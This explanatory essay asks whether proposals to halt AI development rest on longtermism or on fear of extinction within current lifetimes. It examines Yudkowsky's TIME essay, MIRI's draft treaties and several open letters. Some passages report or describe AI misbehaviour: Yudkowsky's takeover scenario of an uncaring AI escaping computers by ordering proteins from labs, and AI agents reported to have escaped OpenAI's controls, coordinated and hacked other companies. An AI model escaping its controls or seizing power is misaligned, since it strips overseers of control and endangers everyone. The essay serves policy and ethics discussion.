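# Do calls to halt AI rest on longtermism or on the risk of extinction within our lifetimes?

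## What are the two justifications, and why are they confused?

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide, and to enforce the stop against any company or country that continues. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at every cognitive task, could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the danger, brought the demand to a wide public with an essay in 2023. Supporters have since published a draft treaty and a best-selling book, and held street protests.

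Critics often attribute calls to halt AI to longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that people who may live in the distant future matter a great deal. Many advocates instead argue that AI could kill people alive today. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, told about 150 demonstrators that companies might soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill all of them and him, according to *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr. Either reason can lead someone to support a halt, so their support doesn't show which reason they hold.

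### One policy, two arguments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out the demand as a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need official approval, and anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence,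 impose sanctions on states that stay out and, if needed, disrupt their AI projects. The treaty would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

In this debate, a halt means stopping the development of more capable AI, either for a fixed time or indefinitely. Drastic measures are an enforced worldwide ban, an indefinite halt to frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), or military enforcement of either. MIRI's proposed halt is drastic because it is indefinite and enforced. Safety research, audits and ordinary regulation are not drastic, and a much weaker case would justify them.

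The present-lives argument for an enforced worldwide halt runs like this:

1. If development continues, there is a substantial probability that superintelligent AI will kill everyone within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. An enforced worldwide halt would lower that probability a great deal, and no milder measure would lower it nearly as much.
3. The deaths that the halt would prevent among people now alive outweigh everything the halt would cost those same people.
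4. Therefore governments should impose the halt.

The astronomical-value argument reaches the same place by another road:

1. If development continues, there is some probability, perhaps a small one, that superintelligent AI will end human history, whether soon or much later.
2. An enforced worldwide halt would lower that probability by more than any milder measure would.
3. Extinction would forfeit an enormous number of good future lives, a loss so great that even a small cut in its probability outweighs what the halt would cost people now alive.
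4. Therefore governments should impose the halt.

The two arguments differ morally only in premise 3. Most of the public disagreement is about the other premises, where an objection usually applies to both arguments. For instance, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that AI researchers assign probabilities to extinction without any method for arriving at them. If this objection is right, it weakens premise 1 of both arguments and gives no reason to think that longtermism caused the error.

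Premise 3 of the present-lives argument is also less obvious than it looks, because caring only about people now alive does not settle the matter in favour of a halt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone. But his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of existing people and concludes that they should often accept even a high risk of this, because the same technology might cure the diseases and ageing that will otherwise kill them.

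### Who counts, and what would be lost

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is "a key" moral priority, while strong longtermism holds that it is "the key" priority, the dominant one. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has done much to popularise both views, draws this distinction in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), and adds that he prefers to promote the weaker view.

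Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the strong thesis more exactly in *The case for strong longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and its benefits there are much larger than its benefits in the near future. They suggest that the far future begins about a hundred years after the decision. Because the thesis is comparative, a strong longtermist can agree that eight billion deaths would be horrific and still think that more is at stake in the far future.

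A different distinction concerns whose interests count. Bostrom's person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. Philosophers often use "person-affecting" more loosely. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* applies it to any view on which creating people with good lives is optional, other things being equal, and traces the idea to Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Someone who accepts the slogan can still care about next century's people, provided they will exist whatever we do. A halt is harder to justify on Bostrom's narrower version because it excludes all future people.

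The two justifications are hard to tell apart because extinction would both kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines a case that separates these losses. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but only if they give up having children, and everyone accepts. Human history ends when they die, but nobody has died young. Anyone who thinks this would be a terrible outcome is giving weight to people who never exist. Someone can see nothing wrong with it and still object, as strongly as anybody, to a machine that kills the present population next year. Greaves and MacAskill observe that on a person-affecting approach premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", because people who never exist are not made worse off. Their remark applies to the loss of future generations,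 not to the deaths of the people alive at the time.

Longtermism is also not the same as the impersonal view. Greaves and MacAskill point out that AI might take power, or help a dictator keep it, while a large population lives on for ages. Many people who are neutral about creating new lives would still care how well that population's lives went.

The last pair of terms is extinction risk, the probability that all humans die, and existential risk, the probability that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed, whether by extinction or by some other permanent loss. Bostrom introduced the second term in 2002, and Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces his definition: an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanent worldwide totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed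 nobody. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must go extinct eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, but that extinction so late would not be an existential catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision.

A stranger difference between the two terms is that Bostrom's wording covers intelligent life that originates on Earth, which might include thriving machines. If AI killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation, someone who holds the impersonal view might find some consolation in that, but the present-lives argument gives no grounds for any.

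### When it happens, and whose lives make it bad

"Is AI a long-term concern?" can be a question about when the catastrophe would happen or about whose lives make it bad, those of people alive today or those of future generations. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

| | Only people now alive count | Future people count as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe within a few years** | Everyone now alive dies, children included. | The same deaths, plus the loss of everyone who would have lived later. |
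| **Catastrophe in two hundred years** | Almost nobody now alive is left to die in it, unless medicine has greatly lengthened lives. | Everyone alive at that time dies, plus the loss of everyone who would have lived later. |

Longtermists and people with no interest in the distant future can fear the same near-term disaster for different reasons. Greaves and MacAskill count future lives when they calculate the value of reducing "near-term risk of extinction". Alexander told his fellow effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, that people can fear such a disaster without caring about the distant future. In 2022, he used an estimate that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2052 to tell readers under about fifty that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they knew.

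The two groups differ over a catastrophe that comes late. Bostrom assumes an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years, so a disaster two centuries from now would affect almost no one alive today. But in the same paper he estimates that if superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years, and people alive now would have a personal stake in the 23rd century. They would have that stake only if someone had already built superintelligence and survived the attempt.

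Some apparent disputes about longtermism are actually disputes about when the danger will arrive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records speakers who argue that a danger centuries away can wait, since people living closer to it will be better placed to act. An advocate of the present-lives argument could accept this reasoning and dispute only the claim that the danger is centuries away.

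### Two misleading words

"Existential" sounds like "extinction", and many people use the words interchangeably. Alexander was trying to clear up this subject when he recommended talking about existential risk instead of longtermism. His reason was that it puts the problem plainly: you and everyone you know might die. But the technical definition of existential risk refers to humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes such risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". A critic who knows this literature will hear a longtermist premise in the phrase, while the speaker may have meant only that AI could kill us all. "Imminent risk of extinction" would be clumsier but much harder to misread.

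"Near-term" causes the opposite problem. In one usage, near-term AI risks are harms that AI systems already cause or soon will, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, as opposed to extinction. Speakers in *Why They Disagree* draw this contrast between "present ethical concerns" and existential risk. In another usage the word just means soon, as when Talking Points Memo writes of AI researchers' estimates of a "near-term human extinction event". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, also confuses the two. It reports the longtermist belief that AI is the leading source of existential risk "in this century", and soon afterwards describes the choice at stake as one between "immediate versus distant harms", though a twenty-year-old might not regard this century as distant. If "near-term" means bias and job loss, anyone who worries about extinction looks like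 a long-term thinker, even if they expect it to happen in 2030.

### What a 10% risk means for people now alive

The size of the present-lives argument is easy to compute. Call the probability that launching superintelligent AI kills everyone the catastrophe probability. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and about 8.2 billion people are alive:

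0.10 × 8.2 billion = 820 million expected deaths.

The sum counts only people alive today. "Expected" means an average weighted by probability, so 820 million is not a predicted death toll. In this simple model, either everyone dies or no one does. The figure also measures the danger, not how much a halt would reduce it. A halt that cut the probability from 10% to 5% would prevent 410 million expected deaths, before subtracting any deaths it caused by delaying useful AI.

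The 10% figure is somewhat doubtful, partly because of the confusion of terms just described. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Extinction was only an example of such an outcome in the survey question. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and that too could leave survivors. If half of a 10% existential risk came from futures in which AI took permanent control but let people live, the expected deaths would fall to 410 million. That is still an enormous number, but treating every existential catastrophe as extinction overstates the expected deaths.

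Counting future people matters mainly when the probability is tiny or when a halt would sacrifice a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill consider cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point. On their most cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives, this is worth as much as saving a million people. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the same cut saves 82 lives in expectation.

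Alexander constructs a case in which the better option depends on one's moral view. Suppose a government can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth, and suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. If only people alive now count, the two options are equally good, each preventing the equivalent of 100 million deaths. If future generations also count, preventing the war is far better. Alexander doubts that such ties come up much in practice.

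### Origin, motive and premises

The question of whether calls for a halt "rest on longtermism" conflates three claims that each need their own evidence. The historical claim is that the idea came from longtermism. The psychological claim is that longtermism motivates the people who now call for a halt. The logical claim is that the argument fails unless a longtermist premise is true.

There is good evidence for the historical claim. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, counts his "Astronomical Waste" and his 2013 paper as part of the founding literature of longtermism. Critics often make claims of this sort. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, credits the recent prominence of AI safety to an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks" to publicise a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. (TESCREAL is an acronym for a family of movements;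 the L stands for longtermism.) Even if Torres is right about who spread the idea, that doesn't tell us whether the idea depends on concern for future people. An idea's origin is also only loosely connected to the policies its founders support. Bostrom's work helped to found longtermism, but he has now made a case for moving quickly on AI that considers only existing people.

Still, if most of the high estimates of extinction risk came from one small intellectual community, an outsider would have a reason to discount them. That would somewhat weaken the present-lives argument by casting doubt on the forecast in premise 1, but it would not affect the moral premise.

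Motives are harder to establish, because one person can have several. Häggström, who is 58, worries about whether he will reach 65 or die before then "in an AI apocalypse". In the same essay he objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom he also cares about. Describing him as a longtermist or as a man afraid for his life would be accurate but incomplete. The two motives would support different conclusions if the probability of catastrophe were one in a billion, or if the danger were three centuries away. A person moved only by present lives would then have little reason to demand a halt, while a strong longtermist might still have plenty.

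To test the logical claim, one has to remove the longtermist premise and see whether the conclusion still follows; advocates' biographies don't help. The subtitle of *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a Slow Boring article by the commentator Matthew Yglesias, similarly claims that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". The present-lives argument passes the test in the narrow sense that none of its premises involves future people, so rejecting longtermism doesn't weaken it. Its strength depends on the probability of catastrophe, how far an enforced halt would reduce that probability, and what people now alive would give up in exchange.

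## What reasons did Yudkowsky and Soares give for an enforced worldwide shutdown?

Yudkowsky published the most drastic well-known proposal for stopping AI in TIME on 29 March 2023. That same day, an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could take at least half as long.

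In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case again in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI has also published two versions of a treaty that would put a shutdown into law. The main reason given in the essay and both versions of the treaty is that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. Almost nothing in them concerns people not yet born.

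### The 2023 essay

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down every large training run and every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models. He attached a reason to most of the measures:

| Measure | Yudkowsky's reason |
|---|---|
| An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies | China has to see that the United States isn't seeking an advantage. The technology would kill everyone in both countries, whoever built it. |
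| A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lowered over the years | Training algorithms become more efficient, so a fixed ceiling would allow more and more capable systems. |
| Immediate agreements between many countries | Developers could otherwise move the prohibited work abroad. |
| Airstrikes on a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement | A breach of the moratorium is more frightening than a shooting war between nations. |
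| Willingness among allied nuclear powers to run some risk of a nuclear exchange | Preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. |

Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and never on text from the internet. He would have dropped it if it complicated the agreement at all. The exception matters here because medicine is a large part of what people now alive could gain from AI.

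Some readers took the last measure in the table as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note two days later, Yudkowsky denied this and said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that governments should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He thought both world wars had started because it was unclear what would make countries fight, so he also wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance.

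In the same note, he explained why he thought governments might accept such a risk. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large training runs might annihilate "their own populations and all of humanity", they would see no advantage in letting Russia go ahead, even if Russia was certain to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. This argument appeals to national self-interest and doesn't require any concern for later centuries. Someone who counts only people now alive can also consider extinction worse than nuclear war, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

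Yudkowsky acknowledged in another note that an effective treaty might require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He invited critics to argue that his proposal wasn't worth the force it might require, and objected only to those who called it a plea for "violence", because he saw an important difference between lawful and unlawful force.

### Who dies in the essay

In the essay, Yudkowsky said he expected that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die", along with all other biological life.

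Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky's partner had emailed him that her daughter Nina had lost a tooth, on the same day that she saw how well GPT-4 did on standardised tests. He described the grief of watching a daughter lose a tooth while thinking that she won't get the chance to grow up. If governments adopted his measures, he wrote, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened, and that "maybe Nina will live". He thought policymakers would act only once they realised that their own children would die too. Near the end he repeated that everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong".

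These passages are about a child who is already alive, not about future generations, though people often speak of the two together. Under Bostrom's person-affecting view, Nina's interests count in full, and she has more years to lose than most adults.

Yudkowsky didn't mention future generations in the essay or in the notes he added to it. A few phrases suggest a loss larger than the sum of individual deaths, such as his description of the current course as "an undignified way for Earth to die", but he drew no conclusion from them. Conscious AIs were the only beings not yet in existence whose interests he defended. He wrote that nobody knows how to tell whether a system is aware of itself, so companies might unknowingly create and own minds that deserve rights. He considered this uncertainty a reason to stop, but he called the point an aside and said that the danger to humanity didn't depend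 on it.

An essay in a mass-market magazine shows which reasons a writer considers sufficient. He may have others.

### The book and its treaty

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped reports it, is that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Scott Alexander writes in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the book's first part explains why AI is dangerous, the second tells a story of how a disaster might unfold, and the third discusses what to do. He adds that MIRI deliberately chose blunt language because it thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly.

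In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that AI companies don't understand the software they build, and that the companies' work is closer to alchemy than to science, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. They then argue that people lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

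The book's website includes a corresponding treaty, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI explains that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what legislation would help. In the preamble, the member states declare their alarm that superintelligence would kill everybody and bring "the end to all human endeavor". The fear that everybody would be killed is the present-lives argument, while the quoted phrase could refer to the loss of humanity's future or could be a solemn way of repeating the same fear.

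The draft also defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, members would also have to forbid work that brings it materially closer. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the relevant chips, for the safety of the members "and of all life on Earth". MIRI considers a single superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. It advises governments against starting with smaller steps that only keep a later shutdown possible, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

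### MIRI's latest proposal

MIRI's technical governance team revised the treaty in November 2025. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is a lead author, so the revision is better evidence of their institute's position than of their own. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds detail to the limits on training runs and chips described earlier. The ceiling of 10^24 operations is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That model was the first to be trained with more than 10^25 operations, and developers had trained about 30 such models by 2025. A stricter limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model. The limits on research would cover more efficient AI chips and training methods that would make superintelligence much cheaper to build. AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would remain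 legal.

Software is hard for governments to monitor, so MIRI proposes that they control the hardware instead. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors would watch the factories and follow the chips to monitored buildings. Any member could ask for an inspection at short notice, and the United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check for cheating. A member would have five days to reply to an inquiry about its conduct.

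If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence. An attacking state would have to limit the harm to bystanders, explain its reasons in public and stop once the AI work stopped. A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. Yudkowsky's essay has none of these safeguards. MIRI gives a different reason for including force in the treaty. States that grasp the danger might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty, and inspections and penalties give them something else to try first.

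The halt has no end date, though members would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

MIRI says the treaty's primary purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also list misuse by malicious actors, geopolitical instability, and war as reasons for it. Those dangers could justify some controls even if nobody expected AI to kill everyone.

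### The argument, and the premise that carries it

The case that runs through these texts can be put as follows:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die.
2. Unless governments prevent it, someone will build it before researchers know how to make it safe.
3. Nobody will get a second attempt, because the people who could have learned from the first failure will be dead.
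4. Only a worldwide prohibition, backed by force, would stop every possible builder.
5. For people now alive, near-certain death is worse than anything the prohibition would cost them, including some risk of war.
6. Therefore governments should impose the prohibition.

The second and fourth premises explain why Yudkowsky rejects milder measures. He wrote in TIME that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because they think others would carry on if they quit. A national ban or a six-month pause would not solve that problem.

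The moral case rests mostly on the first premise, because accepting it makes the fifth almost trivial. People who are nearly certain to die if development continues have little to lose by stopping it. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 article in The New York Times, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter, at their first meeting, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Although he said this in conversation, it gives a sense of what "almost certainly" means.

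Bostrom's figures show how much depends on the number. Take his averages of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 for people who survive its arrival, and suppose for simplicity that a failure kills everyone at once. If the catastrophe probability is 99.5%, building superintelligence immediately gives them an average of

0.005 × 1,400 = 7 years,

which is far worse than 40. At 90%, the average is 140 years, and building it immediately beats never building it. Yudkowsky isn't proposing that humanity never build superintelligence, and waiting could be better than either option if research made it safer in the meantime. But at 90%, a person who counts only present lives can no longer justify a long halt just by pointing out that everyone will probably die. They also have to show that the halt would buy enough safety to be worth the wait. At 99.5%, they hardly need to.

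MIRI makes this claim more strongly in some texts than in others. In its *Summary*, MIRI calls catastrophe only "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods, which could mean anything above about 50%. A reader who puts the chance of extinction nearer 10% has a serious reason to worry about AI, but not the reason given in the book's title, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence.

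### Is near-certain death a reasonable forecast?

In TIME, Yudkowsky supports his forecast by arguing that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people, or about sentient life in general. He says an AI that didn't care would use the atoms in our bodies for something else. People would lose any conflict with it, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. It wouldn't stay inside computers for long, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order.

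These steps make a disaster plausible, but not obviously 99.5% likely. If the forecast needs all four to hold, and they are independent, each has to be about 99.9% certain. If each is 95% certain, the combined probability falls to about 81%. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the steps support one another, and that an AI much more intelligent than us would have many ways to defeat us. The second step looks the weakest, since an AI that had taken over might leave some people alive for reasons of its own, or because doing so took very few resources.

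Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and notes that he and Soares don't represent the scientific consensus. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a much more hostile article, adds that in 1996 Yudkowsky expected computers to overtake human intelligence in 2021, and soon moved the date to 2025. These misses are a reason to discount his confidence, especially about dates, but they are weaker evidence about whether building superintelligence would be fatal. Shariatmadari similarly concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and warns readers that they have every incentive to disbelieve the argument.

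In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to AI agents that escaped OpenAI's controls in the spring and summer of 2026, coordinated in large groups and hacked other companies. These incidents give some support to the claim that developers can't reliably control the systems they already have. They are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because these agents were far less capable and people were able to shut them down.

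Yudkowsky has been consistently pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes an online post from April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, "or even try very hard". A year later, in his notes to the TIME essay, he said that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

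### Longtermism and the long future

Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor MIRI's summary of its treaty contains the word "longtermism" or an argument based on the number of people who might live in the future. Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) calls Yudkowsky a longtermist ideologue and cites a reply he posted the same month as the essay, in which he hoped that survivors of a war to stop AI would still have a chance of "reaching the stars someday". The reply is evidence, absent from the essay, that he cares about humanity's distant future, but none of the premises above depends on that concern.

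Truthdig makes a different accusation, that Yudkowsky and Soares are hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. A person can want this for themselves and their friends without giving any weight to future generations, so even if the accusation is true, the two men needn't be longtermists.

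The people behind these proposals don't reject superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that people could in principle survive creating something much more intelligent than themselves, and that an AI could in principle learn to care about us. The November 2025 treaty would prevent only the "premature" creation of superintelligence, in the words of its title. MIRI hopes that some of the time gained will go into research on "the safe design of superhuman minds".

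Wanting to build superintelligence later might seem longtermist, because many people now alive would die during the wait. If the halt lasted thirty years from 2023, Nina would be in her thirties when it ended, but most people who were already seventy would be dead. How much they would lose depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, they would lose almost nothing, because the superintelligence that might have cured them would almost certainly have killed them. If the danger is closer to 10%, some of them would be giving up a good chance of a much longer life, and they could reasonably ask who they were giving it up for.

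## What reasons do other campaigns and open letters give?

Yudkowsky and MIRI's main reason for wanting to halt AI is that superintelligence would kill everyone. Other letters and campaigns mostly ask for less and give a wider mix of reasons, including lost jobs, propaganda, surveillance and the loss of human control over AI. Several also warn of extinction. The best-known letters don't appeal to future generations or to the number of people who might one day live.

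That is weaker evidence about motives than it may seem, because those who draft an open letter want signatures from people who disagree with one another, and so tend to leave out reasons that would put some of them off. Most of these texts also ask for something milder than an enforced worldwide ban or an indefinite halt, and the reasons they give may not support those stronger measures. For example, worry about propaganda may be a good reason to pause for six months but not to bomb a data centre to enforce a ban.

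### The pause letter

In March 2023, Yudkowsky declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had 27,565 signatures by early May. The institute is a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable six-month pause by all the key developers, and a government moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

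The signatories gave their reasons as questions. They asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and falsehood, and whether every job should be automated, "including the fulfilling ones". They also asked whether people should create nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. They added that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make these decisions.

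The letter contains neither the word "extinction" nor a claim that AI will kill anybody. The closest phrase, "replace us", could mean the end of the species, but it could also mean that people live to see machines take over their work and their governments. The footnotes are just as mixed. The first lists Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, alongside a study of the labour market and a paper on the dangers of large language models. Soares, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk all signed the letter, probably not all for the same reason.

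The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for isn't drastic. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter didn't imply a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. It added that its answers didn't necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

The letter's signatories also wanted powerful AI systems to be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and a government that took this literally might keep a moratorium in place for decades. But they asked for a pause of six months, and presumably many of them would have refused to sign a call for thirty years. Their reasons are therefore reasons for a short pause, unless they have said otherwise elsewhere.

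### A single sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

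This statement mentions the risk of extinction but doesn't call for a halt. Two of its most prominent signatories were running companies that were trying to build more capable AI. They could consistently accept that extinction is a serious risk and still reject a halt if they thought that careful development would reduce the risk more, or that a halt wouldn't last. Signing the statement is therefore good evidence that someone worries about extinction, but it is no evidence that they support drastic measures.

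The sentence also doesn't specify whose lives make extinction bad. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war perhaps favours the present-lives reading, since governments prepare for both mainly to protect citizens who are already alive, but a longtermist could sign the statement just as easily. The organisers kept it short deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they acknowledged that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and said they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. Any explanation of why extinction matters would have made the sentence longer and probably put off some signatories.

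### A ban that its signatories describe differently

The Future of Life Institute went much further on 22 October 2025, when it released the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures.

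Two people who signed the statement disagree about how drastic it is. One, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The other, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement of the statement, quotes Russell and presents the proposal as an alternative to slowing AI down in general, one that would let companies keep building controllable tools for health, energy and education.

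The first description seems closer to the statement's wording, since a prohibition with no end date is indefinite and scientists might take a very long time to reach a consensus, if they ever do. But the statement doesn't include limits on computing power, inspectors or penalties, whereas MIRI's treaty has all three and permits military force as a last resort. Someone could sign the statement while imagining a licensing system much like the one for new medicines. It is fair to count the statement as a call for an indefinite ban on superintelligence, but not to assume that everyone who signed it would support a war to enforce one.

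The statement itself gives no reasons, but the institute listed some in its announcement: economic displacement, lost freedoms, the erosion of dignity and human control, threats to national security, and finally "even the possibility of human extinction". "Even" might mean that the institute considers extinction the least likely of these harms, or only that it is the worst.

The signatories whom Hardin quotes differ a good deal among themselves:

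- Russell points out that developers themselves give the technology "a significant chance to cause human extinction".
- Prince Harry wants AI to "serve humanity, not replace it".
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian, fears that superintelligence would break the "operating system of human civilization", and would rather have tools that "help real people today".
- The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that will "groom our kids" and fill their parents' time with worthless content and advertising.
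- Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, objects that the companies never asked humanity whether it agreed.

"Children" is a poor label for a reason because it covers different concerns. Yudkowsky wrote about a girl who might be killed before she grew up. Gordon-Levitt is talking about what chatbots and feeds do to children who will grow up, and that harm would justify rules about products for children far more easily than a ban on superintelligence. Both concerns are about children already alive and don't depend on how many more are born.

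None of the signatories quoted in the announcement mentions future generations. The institute also reports that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. Most people alive today would still be here to suffer the consequences, which makes it easier to make the case without appealing to future generations.

### Employees who want brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies building frontier AI published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. They didn't call for a halt, or for anyone to use the tools yet.

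The frontier lab employees' reason was that AI may soon automate AI research, so that its capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They didn't write that anyone might die. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter and reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the drafters left out the full scale of the danger on purpose, so that people with milder views could sign. Soares criticised them for this. He suspected that outsiders would take "address emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of their test environments, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He also objected to the letter's hopeful opening. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately.

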